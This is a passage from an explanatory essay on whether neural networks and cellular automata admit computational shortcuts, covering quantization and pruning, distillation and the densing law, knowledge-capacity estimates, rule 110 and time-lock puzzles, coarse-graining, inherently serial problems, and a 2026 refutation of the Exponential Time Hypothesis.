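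Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the learning rate explains much of this effect. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and engineers usually lower it toward the end of training. In the paper's measurements of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, quantization error rose early in training, stayed roughly flat for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell.

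They also repeated part of the 2024 experiment with models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, quantization error again grew with the amount of data. With a schedule that keeps the rate constant and lowers it only at the end, the error grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one.

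This reply is strong because a law about data alone should hold under both schedules. But it doesn't rule out an effect of data, which still appeared in the 70-million-parameter model. The controlled experiments also used small models.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think the cause is how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from their final values. When the rise is steeper, rounding does more harm and the weights need more bits to specify. They found that the steepness increased sharply as the learning rate fell, and that averaging the weights from several points in training, instead of lowering the rate, made the rise gentler. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 125 million parameters, where averaging gave almost the same prediction quality as lowering the learning rate,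 with about a quarter less curvature. Two networks that perform almost equally well can therefore differ in how well they compress because of how their training ended.

### What compressibility proves

The results support the claim that large language models have shorter descriptions than their parameter counts suggest. Four bits per weight are usually enough for models with several billion parameters. But these descriptions are still billions of bits long, and a shorter description does not by itself provide a way to compute a model's output in fewer steps.

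A program that simulates rule 30 might store each cell as a 16-bit number. Rewriting it to use one bit per cell would cut its memory use by a factor of 16, but it wouldn't help anyone predict row one million without computing the rows before it. Quantization does much the same for a neural network. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, a forward pass through Llama-3.1-8B took 1.92 trillion arithmetic operations both before and after 4-bit quantization. The quantized model can respond faster because the chip has less data to move, but it still goes through the same layers.

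Pruning can reduce the total work, but only by a constant factor. Removing half of the weights can at most halve the multiplications, and ordinary hardware often still multiplies by the zeros that replace the removed weights. In the same tests, unstructured pruning made the model 2% faster, while the 2:4 pattern made it about 70% faster. A computation can allow constant-factor savings like these and still be irreducible under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. The shortcut for rule 90, by contrast, saves a larger and larger factor as the pattern grows.

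Removing whole layers comes closer to a shortcut because it saves sequential steps as well as total work. But Wu and colleagues found that removing a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on PopQA from 26.0% to 2.3%.

Compression also doesn't make a network easy to understand. Removing half the weights of a neuron with 4,096 inputs leaves 2,048, and nothing in the procedure makes the remaining ones correspond to ideas a person would recognize. SparseGPT may even make them harder to interpret, since it changes the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Quantization keeps every connection, and even at 4 bits each, the 7 billion weights in Suzuki and Wang's example would take about seven years to read.

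## Distillation as a test of how much fits in a small model

In distillation, engineers train a new network (the student), usually a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing network (the teacher). Pruning and quantization instead start from the existing network's weights. A smaller student that gave the same outputs as its teacher would be a shortcut for predicting the teacher, because it would take less total work to run. It would also save sequential steps if it had fewer layers. Most experiments, however, measure how well the student does on a test rather than how well it predicts the teacher.

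### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its standard form in 2015. Suppose a teacher classifies pictures, and its last layer scores one picture 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The correct label is just "dog", but the probabilities also show that the picture looks much more like a wolf than a car, so the student can learn more from each example. To give the smaller probabilities more influence, Hinton and colleagues divided the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 69%, 25% and 6%.

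The student computes its own probabilities in the same way, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower

Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i))

where p(i) is the teacher's probability for class i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the classes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The same method works for language models, with one probability for each possible next token. But companies often keep their models' probabilities private, and the teacher and student may split text into different tokens. Engineers can then train the student on text the teacher wrote, which carries less information than the probabilities. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) points out that matching probabilities raises or lowers the student's probability for each token as needed, whereas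 a student trained on complete answers struggles to match how likely the teacher is to give each answer.

### Training on written reasoning

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual way to distill reasoning. The teacher model attempts problems with known answers, and for each one it writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it reads back before it answers. Engineers discard every response with a wrong final answer, and the student model learns to predict the remaining responses token by token.

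The gains from distillation can be modest. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter one as the student. The teacher averaged 67.9% on four reasoning tests and the student 33.1%. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities raised its average to 39.2%, which closed 18% of the gap.

Lei and colleagues suspected that the teacher's reasoning was too unlike anything the student would write, so they first retrained the teacher, rewarding it for correct answers and for reasoning to which the student also gave a high probability. A student distilled from the retrained teacher averaged 45.5%, closing 36% of the original gap. Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The StrategyQA test consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should earn about 50%. The student scored 35.8%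 on it before distillation and 44.5% after the best version of distillation, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses and the teacher's probabilities are used to improve each token, so the training corrects mistakes the student actually makes. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports results for three teachers with the same starting student, which averaged 41.6% on three sets of math competition problems.

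| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score afterwards | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 60.5% | 56.6% | 80% |
| Skywork | 71.1% | 49.4% | 26% |
| R1-7B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 9% |

JustRL and R1-7B have similar scores, but their students ended up 13 points apart. If the researchers had tried only R1-7B, they might have concluded that the student was too small to do much better. As with pruning, one failure would not have proved that the model was too small.

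Distillation may also add less than a higher score suggests. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared students' first-try accuracy after distillation with the share of problems they had solved at least once in 32 or 48 tries before it. Distillation raised every student's average first-try accuracy, but that accuracy didn't exceed the earlier share on any benchmark. Perhaps the students mostly became more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Greater reliability can't explain all of the improvement, because one student with 4 billion parameters also did clearly better than before on the hardest benchmark when it had many tries.

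### The densing law

Small models have improved quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

(parameters that a reference model would need for the same score) / (the model's actual parameters)

"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 does as well as a reference model with 12 billion. The estimates come from a series of small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, trained to work out how scores should grow with size. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By late 2024 the best models had reached about 3.

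Across 29 open models, the highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version of the study, which Tsinghua University describes in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months. This means the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves every 3.5 months. Over a year, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 10.8, so a model with 6.5 billion parameters would match last year's model with 70 billion. Over three years, the factor would be about 1,250 and 56 million parameters would be enough, but the trend seems unlikely to continue for that long.

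Xiao and colleagues credit most of the growth in density to more and better training data, so distillation does not seem to be the main cause. The first Llama models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. The researchers also compared several small models with the larger models from which they were distilled or pruned. Only Google's Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. The others, including the Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, had lower densities, possibly because they were not trained for long enough.

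This comparison doesn't isolate what distillation contributed. That would require comparing each student with a model of the same size that had the same training but no teacher. Distillation and newer training data also overlap as causes, because some of the newer data is text that other models wrote, and training on it is a form of distillation. Xiao and colleagues do not quantify the contribution of either cause.

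The measurements are open to doubt. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that test questions may have leaked into training data, which would inflate the scores of newer models. Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence ask in the blog post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* whether the trend might simply reflect the increasing computation spent on training small models. Even if it does, the trend is still evidence that short descriptions of these abilities exist, though developers would have found them through longer training rather than better methods.

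### Skills and facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that the densing law holds for skills but not for facts. A model that learns a general method for addition can add any two numbers, so better training can fit the skill into fewer parameters. But the model has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened. If the year could be any from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and specifying one takes about 9 bits.

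Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Many of the harder ones ask for the founding year of an institution, or for a computer scientist's research field and one example of their work. Li sorted the questions with six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

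For 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li then fitted the equation

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × (months since January 2024)

The coefficient b₁ was 0.149, so doubling a model's size adds 0.149 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.045 (4.5 percentage points). If density doubles every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should gain the same 4.5 points in that time, or 0.0129 a month. The measured monthly gain, b₂, was 0.0013 (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which is far below the prediction and indistinguishable from zero.

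Published scores on other tests follow the same pattern. The table shows how much open models of a fixed size gained each month. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, while GPQA Diamond requires the most reasoning.

| Test | Number of models | Gain per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 |
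| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 |

Benjamin and Lawrence replicated an earlier version of the study and found serious problems. The code treated negative scores as zero, contrary to the paper's description, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both reduced the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But they still found no improvement over time in any of their checks, including those that controlled for the developer and the model family. Li has since changed the scoring and removed many of the ambiguous questions.

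The scoring could also have hidden an improvement, but it probably didn't. In the current version, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, so newer models would score lower if they admitted ignorance more often. But the earlier version subtracted points for wrong answers and also showed no improvement.

Li overstates the result by calling it a "falsification". As Benjamin and Lawrence point out, Xiao and colleagues never meant the densing law to cover factual recall. The law also describes the best model at each date, whereas Li's equation describes the average one. Li's result rules out progress at the rate of the densing law, but not slower progress. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.0033 a month, the number of parameters needed for a given level of recall would still halve about every 14 months.

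The gains in reasoning may not all come from compression. A model can do better on hard problems by writing a longer chain of thought, which takes more computation. A model with a tenth of the parameters that writes ten times as much text saves memory but little or no total computation, and it needs more sequential steps. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future measures of density should count the computation needed for an answer instead of the number of parameters.

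### How many facts a parameter can hold

Li cites two estimates of how much a language model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts and found about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues later used a different method and found about 3.6. At 2 bits, a founding year takes four or five parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters could store at most about 1.5 billion founding years. In practice models store far less, because a fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model learns it. Li also cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data.

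A student's size limits what it can learn. If a teacher with a trillion parameters had filled its capacity with facts, a student with 7 billion parameters could hold only 0.7% of them, however good the distillation. The student could not predict the teacher's answers to most questions about obscure subjects.

But facts are a poor example of irreducibility in Wolfram's sense, because anyone with a suitable database can look them up. A small student that can search such a database might predict many of the teacher's factual answers with much less computation than running the teacher. It would do worse on questions where the teacher's answer is wrong, since the database would give the right one.

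### The capacity gap

Several studies describe a capacity gap, in which a small student learns less from a very capable teacher than from a weaker one. Kajitsuka and colleagues reexamined the evidence and noticed that earlier studies had compared students only with each other. When they added the students' scores from before distillation, they found that training on the teacher's reasoning had lowered math scores in most cases, so those experiments had mainly shown which teacher lowered scores less.

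They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers scored much higher than students. One comparison used teachers with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. Distillation consistently helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of these, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, but this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students. The other comparison used two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one of which wrote much longer reasoning. In that comparison, the capacity gap appeared on only two of ten tasks.

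Eight out of eleven is weak evidence for a capacity gap because most of the results come from single training runs and small test sets. When the team repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap held up consistently. On tasks where one teacher was far better than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's. This was mainly because the better teacher solved more problems and so supplied more training examples, not because it explained them better. An engineer choosing between teachers should therefore usually pick the stronger one if its advantage is large, after checking that distillation helps at all.

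### A minimum width

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose a limit that depends on a student's width, the number of values in each of its internal signals. They assume that a network represents features, such as whether a text is in French, as directions in these signals. Since only a few features are active at any time, a network can represent many more features than its width. If each feature is inactive a fraction α of the time, a student of width d can hold at most d × g(α) features, where

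g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) × ln(1/(1 − α)))

One layer of Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024, has an estimated 28,665 features, each inactive 99.24% of the time. This makes g, the number of features a model can hold per unit of width, about 27, so a student of width 128 can hold roughly 3,450 of them. According to the theorem, the student's error is at least the combined importance of the features it has to drop, assuming that it keeps the most important ones and that width is the main bottleneck.

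Sarkar and Deka distilled the model into five students with the same number of layers but different widths. The remaining divergence from the teacher fell from 1.320 at width 128 to 0.586 at width 1,024. This trend fits the theorem, but almost any theory would predict that students with more parameters do better.

The widest student's error should have been close to zero according to the formula. Sarkar and Deka account for the remaining 0.586 by adding a constant, which they attribute to the architecture. But this student had the teacher's width, depth and vocabulary, so in principle it could have had the teacher's exact weights and a divergence of zero. The constant therefore more likely reflects limited training, which covered only about half a billion tokens. The same constant makes up 44% of the narrowest student's divergence, so the experiment does not support their conclusion that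 no training method can help students below a certain width.

The narrow students kept more information than the number of lost features suggests. A simple classifier applied to the student of width 128 could tell whether a text was in French, contained code or concerned law about as accurately as one applied to the teacher. The student had mostly lost finer distinctions, so it may predict the teacher's general behavior much better than its exact words.

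### Students that disagree with their teachers

Other students have also failed to match their teachers, as the widest one did. In 2021 Samuel Stanton and colleagues found that a student can do well on a test yet often disagree with its teacher, even when it is large enough to match the teacher perfectly. They traced much of this disagreement to the difficulty of training. They also found that closer agreement with the teacher did not always make a student more accurate on new data.

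This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the student to predict the teacher, though little to a company that wants a cheaper model. Suppose the student and teacher each answer 80% of the questions correctly on a test with four options. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they give the same answer only about 65% of the time. An answer key would predict the teacher better, matching it 80% of the time. The student would also reproduce only about 7% of the teacher's mistakes, and those mistakes are usually what people most want to predict.

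Closely related models' mistakes are correlated, but they often differ. Li took obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models gave the same wrong answer. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1, which probably share most of their training, did so 23% of the time. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to use the same weights, did so 56% of the time. Models from different companies typically had no wrong answers in common. The samples are small, and the test covers only rare facts, where a model's answer may be little more than a guess.

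Conversely, a student can predict its teacher very well and still fail at the real task. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analyze a simple network that learns from a teacher with a blind spot, meaning that the teacher lacks one of the factors that determine the right answer. They prove that the size of the blind spot doesn't affect how well the student imitates the teacher, but that the student's error on the real task grows with it.

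## Theorems and tests on shortcuts through step-by-step computation

A short description doesn't guarantee a shortcut. Rule 30 is the usual example, though nobody has proved that it has no shortcut. Mathematicians can prove more about rule 110.

Under rule 110, a cell turns black if it or its right neighbor was black, unless it and both its neighbors were black. Eight bits specify the rule, yet it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The starting row encodes the program and its data, and moving patterns in the later rows perform the steps by colliding.

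For rule 90, the work of finding a cell's value grows only with the number of digits in the step number. If a method could do the same for rule 110 from every starting row, it would give the result of any exponential-time program in far less than exponential time, because rule 110 can run programs with only a moderate (polynomial) slowdown. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that this is impossible. So rule 110 has no general shortcut as good as rule 90's. The proof doesn't rule out smaller savings, or shortcuts from particular starting rows.

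### Time-lock puzzles

In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a calculation to be slow. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product N. The solver starts with 2 and squares repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. Each squaring depends on the previous result, so extra processors help little, and nobody knows a substantially faster method for a solver who has only N.

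The maker has a shortcut. The answer is the remainder of 2^(2^t) after division by N, and someone who knows the primes can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, then N = 77, and the slow method goes through 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. When the slow method takes a trillion squarings and N has 2,048 bits, the maker needs only about 2,100, which saves both total work and sequential steps.

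So a process can have an excellent shortcut that outsiders have no feasible way to find. This depends on factoring N being hard, which nobody has proved, and a large quantum computer would break the puzzle. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce anything like a time-lock puzzle, but a deep enough network could carry out the squarings. Therefore, unless factoring turns out to be easy, no theorem can show that every network has a shortcut people could feasibly find.

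### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Physicists rarely need to know the exact state of every particle. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether automata that seem irreducible can be predicted in less detail.

They divide the row into blocks of N cells and look at it only every N steps. A function P, the projection, gives each block a single color. Let F(x₁, x₂, x₃) be what the middle one of three neighboring blocks turns into after N steps. The projection is valid if, whenever

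P(x₁) = P(y₁), P(x₂) = P(y₂) and P(x₃) = P(y₃),

it is also true that

P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = P(F(y₁, y₂, y₃)).

In other words, if two groups of three blocks have the same colors, their middle blocks must still match in color N steps later. The colors then follow a coarse rule of their own, and running it gives the colors with N times fewer cells and N times fewer steps. This reduces total work by a constant factor, but the reduction can grow without limit if the coarse rule itself has a shortcut.

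Israeli and Goldenfeld's main example is rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns. Under this rule, a cell is black if it and both neighbors were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbor was black. They group the cells into blocks of three and color a block black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both neighbors were black.

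Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, because every other arrangement leaves a white cell among the three. Likewise, five come only from seven, and seven from nine. So a block of three cells is all black after three steps only if it and its two neighboring blocks were all black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks.

Rule 128 is easy to predict because black regions shrink by one cell on each side at every step. But the forecast it gives for rule 146 contains little information. A block is black after 30 steps only if 63 particular adjacent cells were all black at the start, which has a probability of about one in ten billion billion in a random row. The coarse version of a random row therefore turns white almost at once, while rule 146 keeps producing a complicated pattern that the forecast does not capture.

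Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for coarse versions of all 256 elementary rules and found them for 240. The 16 failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tentatively attributes the failures to limited computing power. There are 65,534 ways to project blocks of four cells onto two colors (excluding the two that make every block the same color), but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for blocks of six. Rule 30 may therefore have a coarse version at a larger scale, but that version might not be easy to predict.

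The predictable coarse version of rule 110 is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If the projection colors that block black and all others white, every block after the starting row is white. This forecast is always correct, but its only content is that 01010 will not reappear. Other coarse versions of rule 110 discard less information but still need to be run step by step.

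In the longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld look for better examples among other automata that can carry out any computation. One of these, with 14 colors, has a four-color coarse version in which nothing ever changes. The coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of permanent structure and leaves out everything that moves. This is more informative than the result for rule 110, though it depends on how they chose to fill some gaps in the automaton's rule.

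Israeli and Goldenfeld also offer a reason to expect coarse versions in general, and here the rule's short description does help. The rule for blocks of four cells is a table of 16,384 bits, but the eight bits of the original rule generate all of it, so the table is full of regularities. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a two-color coarse version, compared with only about one in 16 million random four-color automata. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. Much of their evidence concerns patterns that can never recur, as with rule 110, but they saw the same trend when they required the projection to color half of the blocks black.

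They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, since an irreducible system can still have a simple large-scale theory. That is a fair answer to the claim that irreducibility makes science impossible, but it doesn't settle Wolfram's doubt about whether the predictable features include the ones people want. The automaton's rule determines which projections are valid, and people can only choose among those. In weather forecasting, the large-scale features people care about happen to be fairly predictable.

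### Finite automata in a few layers

Some step-by-step processes have exact shortcuts that neural networks can learn. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs two states and switches between them at every 1.

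The obvious way to find whether a string of 1,024 bits has an odd or even number of 1s is to add the bits one after another, which takes 1,023 additions. Alternatively, we can add the bits in pairs, keeping only whether each sum is odd or even, then do the same with the 512 results, and so on until one bit is left after 10 rounds. This still takes 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 additions, but those within each round can run at the same time, so the number of sequential steps falls from 1,023 to 10. No exact method could reduce the total work much, because changing any one bit changes the answer, so every bit has to be read.

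The same approach works for any finite automaton. Each symbol corresponds to a table that lists the next state for every current state, and two neighboring tables combine into one that covers both symbols. This increases the total work, because with five states each combination takes five lookups, while following the automaton directly takes one lookup per symbol.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers can simulate finite automata without working through every step in order. The number of layers they need grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and many automata need even fewer. For example, a transformer can compute parity in a single layer by using attention (the component that combines information from different positions) to count the 1s and then checking whether the count is odd. But a transformer with a fixed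 number of layers and a reasonable width probably can't keep track of five cups as someone shuffles them. If it could, two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different would be the same.

The team then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. The training data covered at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the networks can't have memorized the answers. However, training was unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best one.

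The learned shortcuts were also less accurate on strings unlike those in training. In the training data for parity, half of the bits were 1s on average, so a string of 100 bits nearly always contained between 35 and 65 of them. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, as one would expect if the network counts the 1s and has learned which of the familiar counts are odd. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time, remained perfectly accurate in both tests. Liu and colleagues could fix the transformers by training them to output each intermediate state and rely mainly on recent ones, but these transformers no longer take the shortcut.

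The theorem does not help with rule 110 because the tables become too large. A row of 1,000 cells has 2^1,000 possible states, and every table would need an entry for each state.

### Several steps of the Game of Life

Neural networks trained to predict a cellular automaton several steps ahead often fail. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) designed a convolutional network by hand that predicts n steps of the game exactly, using 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights (only 25 for one step). They then trained networks with the same layout from random weights, on a million random boards each.

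Only 4.7% of these minimal networks learned to predict one step perfectly, and none learned to predict two or more. Tripling the width was enough to raise the success rate above 50% on one step, and quadrupling it was enough on two. For three or more steps, even 24 times the minimal width was not enough. Difficulty did not rise steadily with the number of steps, since wide networks did better on four steps than on three.

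All of these networks had enough layers to carry out each step in turn, so the obstacle was training. As in the parity experiments, a compact solution exists, but gradient descent usually fails to find it. However, Springer and Kenyon counted only perfect networks as successes, and a network that gets a few cells wrong might still be useful.

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) studied how many layers each step takes. A transformer received ten successive 20-cell rows from an automaton whose rule was not in its training data, and had to predict a later row. A four-layer model got 96% of the cells right in the next row, 80% in the second, and less than 75% in the third and fourth. Random guessing would get 50%. Given the rule as well, the model predicted the first two rows almost perfectly, but not later ones.

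When trained to predict four future rows at once, the transformers needed two layers to predict one step accurately, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four. This suggests that they applied the rule repeatedly, using two or three layers per step, and did not find a way to skip steps. They also did better when they generated the rows one by one. Burtsev drew the rules at random from about four billion, so most of them may have no convenient shortcut.

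### Inherently serial problems

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that such limits are common in tasks people want AI to do. They call a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, so a parallel method might need 20 or 400 layers but not a million. They call all other problems inherently serial.

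According to the hypothesis, serial problems include predicting cellular automata and the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. A wider network or more processors cannot replace additional sequential steps in these problems, unless the network becomes exponentially large.

Rule 110 is the clearest case. Finding a cell's state after n steps is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that some of those problems have no fast parallel method, but nobody has proved it, and the whole hypothesis depends on this assumption. A similar argument applies to moving bodies. Billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other can act as the parts of a computer, so predicting the motion of every possible arrangement of balls is at least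 as hard as predicting what a computer will do.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues note that the hypothesis concerns only the worst case and exact answers. A parallel method might still handle most cases that come up in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Both limits matter for moving bodies, since billiard balls are rarely arranged as a computer, and an engineer often needs to know only the pressure of a gas.

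Being inherently serial is also different from being computationally irreducible. Parity has almost no shortcut that saves total work, but it is easy to parallelize. Conversely, an inherently serial problem might have a method that takes only the square root of the original number of steps. That would save many steps in practice, but the number of steps would still grow too fast for the problem to count as parallel.

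The argument is weakest for mathematical questions. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues compare grade-school word problems to circuits in which each calculation depends on earlier results. But such problems usually have only a few steps, and a network with dozens of layers could in principle do all the steps in one forward pass. The theory applies to problems that keep growing while the number of layers stays the same.

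### Chain of thought as extra computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps. Chain of thought removes this limit because the model reads back each token it writes. If a model with 80 layers writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it can perform up to 80,000 layer computations in sequence, each using earlier results. The text stores intermediate results, like the rows that Burtsev's models generated one at a time.

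Experiments by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck suggest that sequential steps matter in practice. On four sets of math problems, one long chain of thought did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. More steps could build on earlier ones in the long chain.

This makes models that reason in text harder to predict. Even with a good shortcut for a single forward pass, the full answer might require thousands of passes in sequence. If the assumption behind the hypothesis is right, no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can match such a model's answers on every problem, however long. Estimating only a model's average output may take far less computation.

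However, a computation that takes many steps may not need all of them. Diffusion models often take hundreds of steps to generate a picture. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a model can solve only problems that a fixed number of layers could solve, even if it takes infinitely many steps. The conditions include good training and an output that does not become more complex as the problem grows. In practice, engineers have distilled diffusion models into versions that take one to four steps with little loss of picture quality, though these versions don't necessarily predict every pixel of the original model's output. Distillation saves total work as well as sequential steps, and it is one of the better examples of a useful shortcut for a real AI system.

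Chains of thought may also contain unnecessary steps. A model can write a page of working for a problem it could have answered at once, and in that case a forecaster could predict the answer without working through the page.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Much of the evidence that shortcuts don't exist is that people have looked for them and failed. In October 2026, this kind of evidence turned out to be wrong in an important case.

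The case concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The input is a list of three-part conditions on n yes-or-no variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but they all still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. If c were 0.1, adding ten variables would double the minimum number of steps.

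Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems had no fast solution. OpenAI then announced an AI-generated refutation, with a proof in Lean. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm takes roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a refutation that the company's model Claude found independently. Claude wrote 14 million tokens to find the core algorithm, with no human input. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another.

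Belief in the hypothesis had rested largely on decades of failed attempts to refute it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a 2024 note about two similar conjectures, each of which says that a known algorithm is close to the best possible. The first reason given for believing them is that many people had tried and failed to do better, though this is "not mathematical evidence". The case for rule 30's irreducibility is of the same kind, but far fewer people have worked on it. The case for the assumption behind the Serial Scaling Hypothesis also rests on failed attempts, although more theorists have studied that assumption than rule 30.

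The refutation doesn't make it likely that every hard problem has a shortcut, and it hasn't yet given anyone a faster way to solve a real problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store such an input. Even if C were 1, the factor in the exponent would be slightly above 1 for a thousand variables and would fall to 0.13 only at 2^10,000 variables. Later algorithms may do better.

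It also doesn't help answer the main questions about step-by-step computation. 3-SAT is a search for one good choice among many, whereas running a cellular automaton or a neural network involves no search, so a faster search algorithm does not by itself let anyone skip steps in a simulation. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would give 3-SAT a polynomial-time algorithm, and whether every polynomial-time problem can be parallelized. The time hierarchy theorem has been proved without relying on any of these conjectures, so no future discovery will give rule 110 a shortcut as good as rule 90's for every starting row.

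## Predicting a neural network's behavior without running it

The theorems about rule 110 concern every possible starting row, but an engineer usually has one network and can read its weights. The most direct test of reducibility is whether the engineer can use those weights to predict something about the network's behavior with less computation than running it.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, reported such a test for a simple type of network. The aim was to find the network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is sampling, or running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. Its squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many runs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and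 colleagues (2026) estimate the average without running the network on any input.

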